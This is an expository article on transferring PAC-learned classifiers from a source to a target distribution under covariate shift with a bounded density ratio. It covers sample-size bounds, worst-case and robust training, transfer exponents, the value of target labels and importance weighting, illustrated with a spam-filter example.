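# Transferring a PAC-learned classifier to a nearby distribution when the density ratio is bounded

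## Source, target and the ratio between them

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to each input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. Learning algorithms build classifiers from labelled examples, and the standard theory of how many examples they need assumes that the classifier will be used on the same kinds of input in the same proportions. In practice the proportions change. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from a user's corporate mailbox and then runs on the user's personal computer, where private mail is much more common. How much the filter's error rate can rise depends on how much more common each kind of email has become. If no input is more than W times as likely in the new setting as in the old one, guarantees from the old setting carry over, but they weaken as W grows.

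Throughout, P is the source distribution, from which the labelled training inputs come, and Q is the target distribution, on which the classifier will be used.

### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning in 1984. In the form that Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives it, there is a class H of candidate classifiers and an unknown rule f, which belongs to H and labels every input. An algorithm receives m inputs, drawn independently from P, together with their labels, and returns a classifier h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from P:

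$$\mathrm{err}_P(h) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[h(x) \neq f(x)]$$

The algorithm is a PAC learner for H if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ that works whatever P is and whichever member of H does the labelling: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the returned classifier has error at most $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ allows for inputs so rare that no reasonable sample contains them, and the $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample. (Servedio's definition also limits running time, which the counts below leave aside.)

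For a finite class, a simple count of examples is enough:

$$m = \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

This works for any algorithm that returns a member of H agreeing with all of its examples. Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove it in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes. A classifier whose error under P exceeds $\varepsilon$ agrees with any one example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so it agrees with all m examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. H contains at most |H| such classifiers, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is at most $\delta$ for the m above. With a million classifiers, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 1,682 examples. Doubling the size of the class adds only about 70 more.

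The calculation needs the sum over the class, and therefore the $\ln|H|$ term, because the classifier that the algorithm returns depends on the sample. Schapire and Mittal show that once we condition on that classifier, the examples no longer behave as independent draws from P, so we cannot apply the calculation to it directly.

All of this is the realizable case, in which some member of H makes no errors. In the agnostic case every member may make errors, and the learner only has to find a classifier whose excess error, meaning its error minus that of the best classifier in H, is at most $\varepsilon$. Agnostic learning needs many more examples. Kandasamy, Thampakkul and Pence (2024), in *Lecture 1/2* of a Wisconsin course, analyse the algorithm that picks whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. Their bound for excess error $\varepsilon$ is $2\ln(2|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$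 examples, or about 350,000 with the numbers above. The $\varepsilon$ is squared because a single mistake no longer rules out a classifier, so the learner has to compare error rates, and a rate observed on $m$ examples fluctuates around the true one by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$.

Most interesting classes are infinite, so $\ln|H|$ is useless for them and is replaced by the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers on a line that label everything to the right of some threshold positive are infinite in number, but they produce only m + 1 different labellings of m points. With two points, no threshold makes the left one positive and the right one negative, so d = 1. Half-planes in two dimensions have d = 3. The VC dimension often matches the number of parameters, but not always. Redko and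 colleagues mention a family of sine waves with one adjustable parameter and infinite VC dimension.

When d is finite, the number of labellings of m points grows only as a polynomial of degree d, so $d \ln m$ can replace $\ln|H|$. The number of examples needed then grows roughly as $d/\varepsilon$ in the realizable case and $d/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic case.

In an intermediate case, a fixed rule determines every label, but H may not contain that rule. This case matters here because the source and target can share a labelling rule that is not in H. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, find that a fixed rule helps only for some classes. If no two classifiers in H disagree on more than K inputs, the number of examples needed grows as $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ for a fixed VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors.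 If there is no such limit, as with half-planes, the number again grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### Any distribution, but the same one twice

Theorists often call PAC learning "distribution-free" because its guarantee holds for every distribution P and the algorithm needs no knowledge of P. But the guarantee bounds the error only on the distribution that supplied the training examples. The algorithm would succeed on Q if it received labelled examples from Q, but the guarantee alone does not establish how well a classifier trained on examples from P will do on Q.

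The proof for finite classes fails at the step that requires a bad classifier to misclassify each example with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. A classifier may err often under Q but so rarely under P that it labels all 1,682 source examples correctly.

Servedio defends the assumption that training and test distributions are the same by comparing the learner to an animal, whose knowledge of which plants to eat on the savannah may be useless in a rain forest. An early objection came from Bartlett and Williamson (1991), who called the assumption unrealistic in *Investigating the Distribution Assumptions in the Pac Learning Model* and bounded the number of examples needed when the two distributions differ.

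### Covariate shift

Transferring a classifier from P to Q requires something to stay the same between them. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same while the distribution of inputs changes ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) gives a typical example, in which someone wants to predict health outcomes in the general population but has data only on people affiliated with universities, who tend to be younger and have better health care. Here, covariate shift means assuming that two people with the same recorded characteristics face the same risks, whichever group they come from. This assumption can fail if the records leave out something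 that matters, such as access to care.

Two other kinds of change look similar. Label frequencies change when, for example, an epidemic makes an illness more common but its symptoms stay the same, so a given symptom becomes stronger evidence of illness. The labelling rule changes when the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change, as when a mailbox owner stops filtering for spam and starts filtering for hoaxes.

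### The density ratio

Covariate shift on its own puts no limit on how far Q may lie from P. The density ratio supplies one. For a finite set of inputs it is

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

and for continuous inputs it is the ratio of the two densities (in general, the Radon–Nikodym derivative dQ/dP). Its use comes from one identity: for any quantity g that depends on the input, the average of g under Q equals the average of $w \cdot g$ under P. Setting g = 1 shows that w itself always averages 1 under P.

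The ratio bound W is the largest value of w. Equivalently, $Q(A) \le W \cdot P(A)$ for every event A, so a classifier's error under Q is at most W times its error under P. W is at least 1, and equals 1 only when P and Q are the same. It is infinite whenever Q produces inputs that P never does. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, describe that case as not fixable in general. The reason is that no amount of source data contains labels for those inputs.

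A second summary of the ratio is its second moment, the average of $w^2$ under P:

$$E_P[w^2] = E_Q[w]$$

Setting g = w in the identity above gives the right-hand side, which shows that the second moment is at most W. The second moment is also at least 1, because it equals 1 plus the variance of w under P. W bounds the ratio at the worst input, whereas the second moment is the average of w over the target and controls how noisy an estimate from weighted source examples is.

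Neither number is a distance in the usual sense, and total variation distance cannot replace them. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Suppose Q takes 1% of its inputs from a set that has probability one in a million under P, and otherwise keeps P's proportions. The total variation distance is only about 0.01, but w on that set is 10,000 and the second moment is about 101. Because total variation depends on the difference between probabilities, an event that is rare under both distributions adds little to it, however large the ratio of its probabilities.

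This can happen without a contrived set. Let P be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and let Q be the same distribution shifted 0.1 to the right. Total variation is about 0.04 and the second moment is about 1.01, but W is infinite because w grows without limit in the right-hand tail. W therefore greatly overstates the difficulty of transfer here, while the second moment is a fair measure of it.

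Conversely, if W is finite, then Q(A) − P(A) is at most Q(A)(1 − 1/W) for every event A, so the total variation distance between P and Q is at most 1 − 1/W.

The error on Q is at most the error on P plus the total variation distance between them. Redko and colleagues describe additive bounds of this kind dating from 2007. More source data cannot shrink the added term. At a distance of 0.01, a classifier with source error 0.0001 might have target error 0.0101, about a hundred times as much.

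Notation and definitions differ between papers. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses P for the target and Q for the source. Pagnoni and colleagues write w for the bound called W here, and their "weight ratio" is the reciprocal of that bound. Redko and colleagues define total variation with an extra factor of 2.

### A two-region example

In the spam filter example, suppose that inputs fall into a common region (work mail) and a rare region (private mail). In the corporate mailbox, 90% of messages are work mail and 10% are private. On the personal computer, the split is even. Within each region, the mix of messages is the same under both distributions, so w takes only two values.

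| Region | Share of P | Share of Q | Ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 50% | 5/9 |
| Rare | 10% | 50% | 5 |

So W = 5. The average of w under P is 0.9 × 5/9 + 0.1 × 5 = 1, as it must be. The second moment is

$$0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{9}\right)^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2 = \tfrac{25}{9} \approx 2.78$$

and 2.5 of that comes from the rare region alone. Total variation is 0.4, the difference between the two shares in either region. In a thousand source examples, about a hundred are private mail, and whatever an algorithm learns about half of its future inputs has to come from those hundred, or from a pattern that the two regions share.

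### What is known about the target

The same P and Q can pose quite different problems, depending on what the person training the classifier knows about Q.

In the most favourable case, that person knows w exactly. For instance, a survey organisation that deliberately samples some groups at higher rates knows those rates. In the example, knowing the two pairs of shares would be enough. A good deal of theory assumes that w is known exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) observes that much existing work assumes either a bounded ratio or an unbounded one that is known exactly.

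More often, the learner has labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) uses this set-up, and Pagnoni and colleagues build it into their definition of learning under shift. In the spam filter example, the user has a few hundred unsorted messages from the personal account. Counting the private ones gives an estimate of w, but estimation is much harder when the inputs don't fall into two neat regions. Feng and Tian judge that such data are enough to deal with the shift "in many cases".

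The last version is the hardest because there are no target inputs, and the only thing known about Q is the value of W. With W = 5, any set of inputs that holds a fifth of the source probability could make up the entire target. In the example, private mail might be anything from none of the target to half of it, and the work mail might all come from one department that sent a fifth of the corporate mailbox. The learner cannot compute weights, so a guarantee has to hold for every Q within the bound. According to Feng and Tian, source data without target data does not suffice in general. Knowing a trustworthy value of W is therefore a strong assumption, since W cannot be estimated from the source examples and has to come from knowledge of how the target arises.

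## Using the source classifier unchanged

Someone who knows nothing about the target except W can train a classifier on source data in the usual way and use it unchanged on the target. They can compensate for the shift by training to a smaller source error, which takes more examples.

### The factor of W

The definition of W implies that a classifier's target error is at most W times its source error. To see when the bound is loose, let A be the set of inputs that a classifier h mislabels, and write the target error as an integral over A:

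$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) = Q(A) = \int_A w \, dP \le W \int_A dP = W \cdot \mathrm{err}_P(h)$$

This holds for every classifier, regardless of the algorithm or hypothesis class it came from. It requires covariate shift, because A must be the same set under both distributions.

The two sides are equal only if every error lies where w = W. Suppose the spam filter from the two-region example mislabels 2% of the corporate mailbox. If all its mistakes are on work mail, where w is 5/9, its error on the personal computer is 1.1%. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of mail, its error stays at 2%. If all its mistakes are on private mail, its error rises to 10%, because it mislabels a fifth of the private messages and these make up half of the target.

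Errors tend to be concentrated where w is large, because the source sample contains relatively few of those inputs, so the last case is less contrived than it may look. Suppose each region contains 1,000 distinct, equally common messages, and a learner memorises the labels of 5,000 source examples and guesses at random on everything else. On average, its sample includes about 99% of the work messages but only 39% of the private ones. Its expected error is 3.5% on the source and 15.4% on the target, 4.4 times as high.

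For any given classifier, some target within the ratio bound attains the worst case. If the source error is below 1/W, multiply the probability of every input in A by W and scale down the rest to compensate. If the source error is above 1/W, a target that lies entirely within A respects the ratio bound, and the classifier is wrong on all of it. So the worst target error over all Q with ratio at most W is

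$$\max_{Q:\, w \le W} \mathrm{err}_Q(h) = \min\bigl(1,\; W \cdot \mathrm{err}_P(h)\bigr)$$

This bound shrinks towards zero as source data accumulate, unlike the additive bounds based on total variation. Additive bounds are more common, though. Only three entries in Redko and colleagues' table of learning bounds multiply the source error by a measure of the shift.

### Training to a smaller source error

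To reach target error $\varepsilon$, train to source error $\varepsilon/W$. For a finite class in the realizable case, the number of examples becomes

$$m = \frac{W\,\bigl(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon}$$

With 1,000 classifiers and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this is 199 examples without a shift and 991 when W = 5. For a class of VC dimension d, the count rises from roughly $d/\varepsilon$ to roughly $Wd/\varepsilon$.

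A single failure probability $\delta$ covers every target within the bound, because the guarantee can fail only if the source error exceeds $\varepsilon/W$. It also covers a target that someone picks after seeing the classifier, provided the ratio still stays below $W$, a condition that is hard to meet if an optimiser picks the target. Underestimating $W$ weakens the guarantee in proportion. If the classifier trained on the 991 examples is used on a target with $W = 20$, its error there could be as high as 20%.

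Pagnoni and colleagues state a general version as their Theorem 1. If an algorithm can learn a class efficiently when source and target are the same, then an algorithm can learn it for any source and target with finite W, in time polynomial in W and the usual parameters. Their proof consists of the inequality above and does not use unlabelled target inputs.

An increase that is polynomial in $W$ can still be large. If an algorithm's requirements grow as $(1/\varepsilon)^k$, running it at $\varepsilon/W$ multiplies them by $W^k$. The formula above has $k = 1$, but with $k = 4$ and $W = 5$ the factor is 625. Pagnoni and colleagues warn that the power depends on the problem and that a shift could easily require orders of magnitude more data.

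The theorem is partly a reply to a 2012 result by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner, which suggests that learning under covariate shift is hard even when W is only 2. In the hard case, the inputs are split into two equal halves, one labelled 0 and the other labelled 1, and the learner does not know the split. The source covers both halves and the target covers only one. With N possible inputs, the learner needs at least about $\sqrt{N}$ examples, counting labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs together. For a million inputs and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the exact lower bound is 892 examples. The square root arises because a target input is informative only if the same input appears in the source sample.

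Pagnoni and colleagues answer that this labelling rule is hard to learn even without a shift. A learner that knows nothing about the split can only memorise labels, which takes a number of examples proportional to N. So the result does not contradict Theorem 1, which assumes a learnable class that contains the rule. The split is a problem for a small class that does not contain the rule, as the agnostic case below shows.

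### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a classifier to minimise its worst error over a set of possible targets, instead of its source error. If only W is known, that set contains every Q within the ratio bound, and the worst error over it is min(1, W · err_P(h)). This never falls when the source error rises, so minimising the source error, as ordinary training aims to do, also minimises the worst-case error.

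*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. A ratio bound of W corresponds to α = 1/W. With W = 5, the worst target is the fifth of the source on which the classifier does worst. If the classifier mislabels 2% of source inputs, that fifth contains all of its mistakes, so the error rate there is 2%/20% = 10%, as before.

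Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a similar theorem for sets of targets within a given f-divergence of the source. An f-divergence is the average under P of some convex function of $w$. If that function is $(w-1)^2$, bounding the divergence is the same as bounding the second moment of $w$. As long as the worst-case error over the set is below 1, it ranks classifiers in the same order as source error does.

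In practice, training algorithms minimise a smooth substitute for the error, such as the logistic loss. With such a loss, the robust objective can select a different classifier, though not necessarily a better one. Hu and colleagues show that, for binary classifiers, robust training has the same solutions as ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers, and lowering it does not always lower the worst-case error rate.

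The equivalence assumes that a classifier is either right or wrong on each input, so it can fail for a classifier that randomises. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which misclassify the same input. With W = 10, any one of the five has a worst-case error of 100%. If one is picked at random for each prediction, the average error is still 10%, but each input has at most a 20% chance of being misclassified, so the error on any target is at most 20%. Zhai and colleagues build such mixtures by boosting, which trains a series of classifiers on data with changing weights, and on four benchmark datasets the mixtures had better tail performance than deterministic models. Noisy labels also break the equivalence if only the distribution of inputs can shift, because an input's expected error then lies between 0 and 1.

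Another option is to assume more about the target. Suppose one filter has a source error of 2%, with all its mistakes on private mail, and another mislabels 3% of each kind of mail. Over all targets with W = 5, their worst-case errors are 10% and 15%, so the first filter looks better. But if only the shares of work and private mail can change, private mail can make up at most half of the target. The worst-case errors are then 10% and 3%, so the second filter is the better choice.

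Hu and colleagues propose training of this kind, in which the user sorts the examples into groups and only the groups' shares can change. They tested it with linear models on eight datasets, using the class labels as groups. On the Adult dataset, ordinary training gave 15.3% error on the training distribution and 30.4% under the worst class proportions allowed. Robust training without groups gave almost the same results, 15.4% and 30.4%, while robust training with groups gave 18.7% and 19.1%. Training with groups lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets, but usually raised the error on the training distribution. The gain depends on the user choosing groups that match how the target will differ.

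### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case the learner controls excess error, which does not always transfer, but does if H contains the best possible classifier. This is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more likely label. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input x has a positive label. Where h disagrees with the Bayes classifier, its chance of a mistake is higher by $|2\eta(x) - 1|$, and elsewhere the two have the same chance. The excess error is the average of these differences. They are never negative, so the change of measure works as before, and the excess error under Q is at most W times that under P.

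Dividing $\varepsilon$ by W increases the number of examples needed by more than in the realizable case. The number grows with the square of $1/\varepsilon$, so it is multiplied by $W^2$. Under the agnostic formula from the previous section, with 1,000 classifiers, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and W = 5, it rises from about 8,500 to about 212,000.

If the Bayes classifier is outside H, then h may do worse than the best member of H on some inputs and better on others, and these differences can cancel under P but not under Q. Suppose the source consists of the two halves from the hard case above, and H contains only the classifier that always answers 0 and the one that always answers 1. Each is wrong on half of the source, so both have zero excess error there. On a target made up of only the half with label 0, the always-0 classifier makes no errors, and the excess error of the always-1 classifier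 rises to 1, although W is only 2 and the labelling rule is the same. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) notes that under covariate shift the best classifier in H can differ between source and target when the Bayes classifier is outside the class.

The bound on total error still holds, since it does not depend on H, but more source data cannot lower it below W times the source error of the best classifier in H. If that source error is 4% and W = 5, the bound on target error cannot go below 20%.

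### When W is infinite

For the two normal distributions in the previous section, with one shifted by 0.1, W is infinite and the bound on target error is empty. The moments of w can still give one. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, apply Hölder's inequality to obtain a bound for every α > 1 (this α is unrelated to the one in CVaR). In the notation used here, and for classification error, it is

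$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \bigl(E_P[w^\alpha]\bigr)^{1/\alpha} \, \mathrm{err}_P(h)^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

As α grows without limit, this becomes the bound with W. At α = 2 it uses the second moment:

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \sqrt{E_P[w^2] \cdot \mathrm{err}_P(h)}$$

The square root makes the second-moment bound loose when the source error is small. In the spam example, where the second moment is 2.78, a source error of 2% gives a second-moment bound of 23.6%, while the bound from W is 10%. The second-moment bound is tighter only when the source error exceeds $E_P[w^2]/W^2$, which is 11% in that example.

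Mansour and colleagues also show that the bounds are nearly tight, by inflating the probability of the error set much as in the worst-case construction above. The gap depends on the moment, though, and it is wide when the second moment is close to 1. A variant of the same argument does better there. The difference between target and source error is the covariance, under P, between w and the indicator of a mistake. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, so

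$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \mathrm{err}_P(h) + \sqrt{\bigl(E_P[w^2] - 1\bigr)\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{err}_P(h)\bigr)}$$

For the two normal distributions and a classifier with 1% source error, the different bounds give:

| Bound | Target error at most |
|---|---|
| Ratio bound W | no limit |
| Hölder, second moment | 10.0% |
| Covariance, second moment | 2.0% |
| Hölder, 30th moment | 1.35% |
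| Exact worst case for this pair | 1.30% |

The amount of data that seems necessary depends heavily on the choice of bound. With 1,000 classifiers and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the Hölder bound with the second moment requires about 4,000 source examples and the covariance bound about 310, compared with 199 when there is no shift. Higher moments give tighter bounds here, but using them requires knowing the tail of w in detail.

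### Sets on which classifiers disagree

The bounds so far allow for mistakes on any set of inputs, but most classes can produce only certain error sets. For example, if the true rule is a threshold on the line, a threshold classifier errs exactly on the interval between its threshold and the true one. We therefore only need to compare the probabilities that P and Q assign to intervals ending at the true threshold.

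Hanneke and Kpotufe build this into their measure of shift. Let h* be the best classifier in H, which they assume to be the same for source and target. A number γ is a marginal transfer exponent from P to Q if there is a constant C such that, for every h in H,

$$Q(h \neq h^*)^{\gamma} \le C \cdot P(h \neq h^*)$$

A finite ratio bound W gives γ = 1 with C = W, but γ can be finite even when W is infinite. They define a second exponent, ρ, in the same way, using excess errors in place of the probabilities of disagreement. The two exponents are equal when there is no label noise. The following noise-free cases come from their paper, with specific exponents chosen here for the last two.

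| Class | Source and target | W | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | P uniform on [0, 2], Q uniform on [0, 1], true threshold at 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Linear separators through the origin | Uniform on two spheres of different radius | infinite | 1 |
| Thresholds | Q uniform; on one side of the true threshold, P's density is proportional to the distance from it | infinite | 2 |
| Thresholds | Q uniform; P's density is proportional to 1/√distance from the true threshold | 2 | 1/2 |

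In the first case, W already gives the right answer. Additive bounds based on the largest difference in a classifier's error between P and Q never go below 1/4 here, because the errors of some threshold classifiers differ by that much.

The spheres have no point in common, so the source data contain no target inputs. Transfer still does not increase the error, because a separator through the origin labels each input by its direction alone, and directions are uniformly distributed on both spheres.

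In the third case, source data are scarce near the true threshold, where the learner needs them. A threshold that is off by t has a source error proportional to t² and a target error proportional to t, so a source error of order 1% can mean a target error of order 10%. Transfer in the opposite direction, from Q to P, has exponent 1. No symmetric distance between P and Q can reflect this difference between the two directions.

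Hanneke and Kpotufe call the last case super-transfer. Source inputs are concentrated near the true threshold, so a learner can locate it more precisely from them than from target inputs. On the interval from −1 to 1 with the true threshold at 0, a source error of 1% corresponds to a target error of 0.02%, while the ratio bound would allow 2%.

The exponent depends on h*, which the learner does not know, so no one can determine it from P and Q alone. It also does not reflect the size of C, which equals W when the density ratio is bounded. If W = 1,000, the exponent is 1, but the learner still needs about a thousand times as much data.

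### What target labels are worth

Labelling target data is the obvious alternative to relying on the source, but it can be slow. Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* gives the example of Apple's voice assistant Siri, which learned from speakers of American English and failed to understand more than 30 million non-native speakers in the United States. Collecting new data and retraining took over five years.

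Suppose a learner has $n_P$ labelled source examples and $n_Q$ labelled target examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe find that the best achievable excess error on the target is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\min\left\{ \left(\frac{d}{n_P}\right)^{\frac{1}{(2-\beta_P)\rho}},\; \left(\frac{d}{n_Q}\right)^{\frac{1}{2-\beta_Q}} \right\}$$

The numbers $\beta_P$ and $\beta_Q$ describe label noise in the source and target. Without a shift, the error falls as $1/n$ when $\beta = 1$, where there is little noise, but only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $\beta = 0$. When $\rho \ge 1$, no algorithm can improve on this rate for every pair of distributions with the same parameters.

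The formula takes the smaller of two terms, one for each sample. A learner that knew which sample was less informative could therefore discard it without worsening the rate. Target labels do little until their number passes a threshold that depends on the exponent. When source and target are equally noisy, $n_P$ source labels are about as informative as $n_P^{1/\rho}$ target labels, ignoring constants and d. With 10,000 source labels, the target sample becomes the more informative one once it has more than about 100 labels if ρ = 2, or about 10 if ρ = 4. If ρ = 1, it has to be about as large as the source sample. The constant matters too. In the realizable case with a ratio bound of 5, 10,000 source labels give about the same error bound as 2,000 target labels.

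Label noise can greatly change how many target labels a given number of source labels can replace. Hanneke and Kpotufe assume only that the same classifier is best under both distributions, not full covariate shift, so source labels may be cleaner than target labels. They suggest controlled laboratory data as a source and noisy real-world data as a target. With ρ = 1, $\beta_P = 1$ and $\beta_Q = 0$, a thousand clean source labels are about as useful as a million noisy target labels.

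In practice the learner does not know ρ or the noise levels. Hanneke and Kpotufe's method keeps every classifier whose error on the target sample is within sampling noise of the lowest, then chooses the one with the fewest mistakes on the source sample. This achieves the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, without estimating ρ. The learner could instead train one classifier on each sample and compare them on held-out target data, but that comparison is only accurate to about $1/\sqrt{n_Q}$, which may be far worse than the accuracy achievable from the source sample.

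Target labels help most when source and target have different best classifiers, because source data then lead to the wrong classifier however many there are. A related procedure of Hanneke and Kpotufe uses the source-trained classifier and switches to the target-trained one only if the target sample shows that the source-trained one is clearly worse. Its guarantee is the smaller of the target-only rate and the sum of the source rate and the excess target error of the source's best classifier. In the example with two constant classifiers, a single target label is enough to identify the right one.

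Hanneke and Kpotufe also consider a buyer who can get labels from either distribution at different prices. Without noise, reaching target error $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon^{\gamma}$ source labels or $d/\varepsilon$ target labels. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 2$, that is $400d$ source labels or $20d$ target labels, so buying source labels is cheaper only if each costs less than a twentieth of the price of a target label. The buyer does not need to know $\gamma$. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure buys batches of both kinds with a budget that doubles each round. After each round, it uses a pool of unlabelled target inputs to check whether all the classifiers that still fit the source labels nearly agree. If they do, it stops and returns the one that does best on the source sample. A separate test can also stop it based on the target labels. The total cost is within logarithmic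 factors of the cheaper option. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and the constants could be large.

Later work suggests that the "smaller of two" form is general. *On the Value of Target Data* converts source error to target error with a power law, whereas *Help Me Help You* (2024) allows a general function δ, the "weak modulus". The best rates expressible through δ again have the form of the smaller of two quantities, the target-only error and δ applied to the source-only error.

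For methods such as nearest neighbours, which do not use a class of finite VC dimension, Kpotufe uses a different exponent that compares the probabilities P and Q assign to small balls around target inputs. Its best case is 0 instead of 1. The exponent is 0 when the ratio is bounded, and 1 when the target lies on a line inside a two-dimensional source, although W is infinite in that case. Here too, target labels start to matter once they outnumber a certain power of $n_P$. Unlabelled target inputs improve the rate by at most a constant factor, but that can still be useful because, with a bounded ratio, W is itself one of those constants.

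## Reweighting the training examples

A learner that knows w(x) for every input, not just its largest value W, can multiply the loss on each source example by w(x). Mistakes then count for more on inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. This method is called importance weighting, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* credits it to Shimodaira's 2000 paper on covariate shift.

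The weights can change which classifier the learner picks. Suppose it must choose between two spam filters in the two-region example, where w is 5 on private mail and 5/9 on work mail. Filter A makes mistakes only on private mail, and filter B only on work mail.

| Filter | Mistakes in 1,000 source messages | Source error | Weight of each mistake | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 20, all on private mail | 2% | 5 | 10% |
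| B | about 30, all on work mail | 3% | 5/9 | 1.7% |

Ordinary training counts mistakes and picks A. Weighted training adds up the weights of the mistakes, which total about 100 for A and 17 for B, and picks B. Dividing these totals by 1,000 gives the target errors, 10% for A and 1.7% for B.

### The weighted error

For m source examples with labels $y_i$, the weighted error of a classifier h is

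$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_w(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. It is an unbiased estimate of the target error, meaning that its average over all possible source samples equals the target error. Every term of the sum has the same average, which follows from the identity for w in the first section. For a finite set of inputs and a fixed labelling rule f, P(x) cancels:

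$$E_P\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)]\bigr] = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x) \neq f(x)] = \mathrm{err}_Q(h)$$

Under covariate shift, the same calculation works with noisy labels. In either case, Q must not produce inputs that P never does.

If H has finite VC dimension and the weights are bounded, a learner that minimises the weighted error approaches the best classifier in H for the target as the sample grows. Using the source classifier unchanged offers no such guarantee, because the best classifier for the source may be poor for the target. In the earlier example with two constant classifiers, the half of the source that never occurs in the target gets weight 0, so a single example from the other half is enough to choose between the classifiers.

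If all the weights are positive, they make no difference in the realizable case. The weighted training error is zero only when a classifier makes no mistakes on the sample, so the same classifiers minimize the error with or without weights. This is also true for any model flexible enough to fit every training example, as many neural networks are.

Being unbiased does not make the estimate accurate on any one sample. If A is the set of inputs that h mislabels, a single source example contributes a variance of

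$$E_P\bigl[w^2\,\mathbf{1}_A\bigr] - \mathrm{err}_Q(h)^2$$

The variance of the weighted error on a single example is 0.02 × 25 − 0.1² = 0.49 for filter A and about 0.009 for filter B. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviations of the two weighted errors are 2.2 and 0.3 percentage points, so the filters are easy to tell apart. With 100 examples, there is a 13% chance that filter A makes no mistakes. Weighted training then usually picks filter A, although its target error is six times B's.

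### How many examples reweighting needs

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound the difference between the weighted error and the target error when w is known. (They call the target P and the source Q.) Their simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent terms strays from its expected value when each term lies in a known range. Weighted losses lie between 0 and W, so for a classifier fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

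$$\bigl|\mathrm{err}_Q(h) - \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_w(h)\bigr| \le W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with W². For a gap of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 738 without a shift and about 18,400 when W = 5.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores how rarely the largest weights occur. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account, and with it Cortes and colleagues obtain

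$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_w(h) + \frac{2W\ln(1/\delta)}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_P[w^2]\,\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

$W$ now appears only in a term that shrinks as $1/m$. The term that shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{m}$, depends on the second moment. In the spam example, this bound requires about 7,000 examples for a gap of 0.05, compared with 15,000 for the one-sided Hoeffding bound.

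The difference is much larger when extreme weights are very rare. In the earlier example, where 1% of the target came from a set with source probability one in a million, W was 10,000 but the second moment was about 101. Hoeffding's bound requires 60 billion examples in that case, while Bernstein's requires about 850,000.

These bounds apply to one classifier fixed in advance, not to one that a learner picks after seeing the sample. For a finite class, Cortes and colleagues extend the Bernstein bound to all classifiers at once by adding the failure probabilities, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)$:

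$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_w(h) + \frac{2W\,(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))}{3m} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,E_P[w^2]\,(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))}{m}}$$

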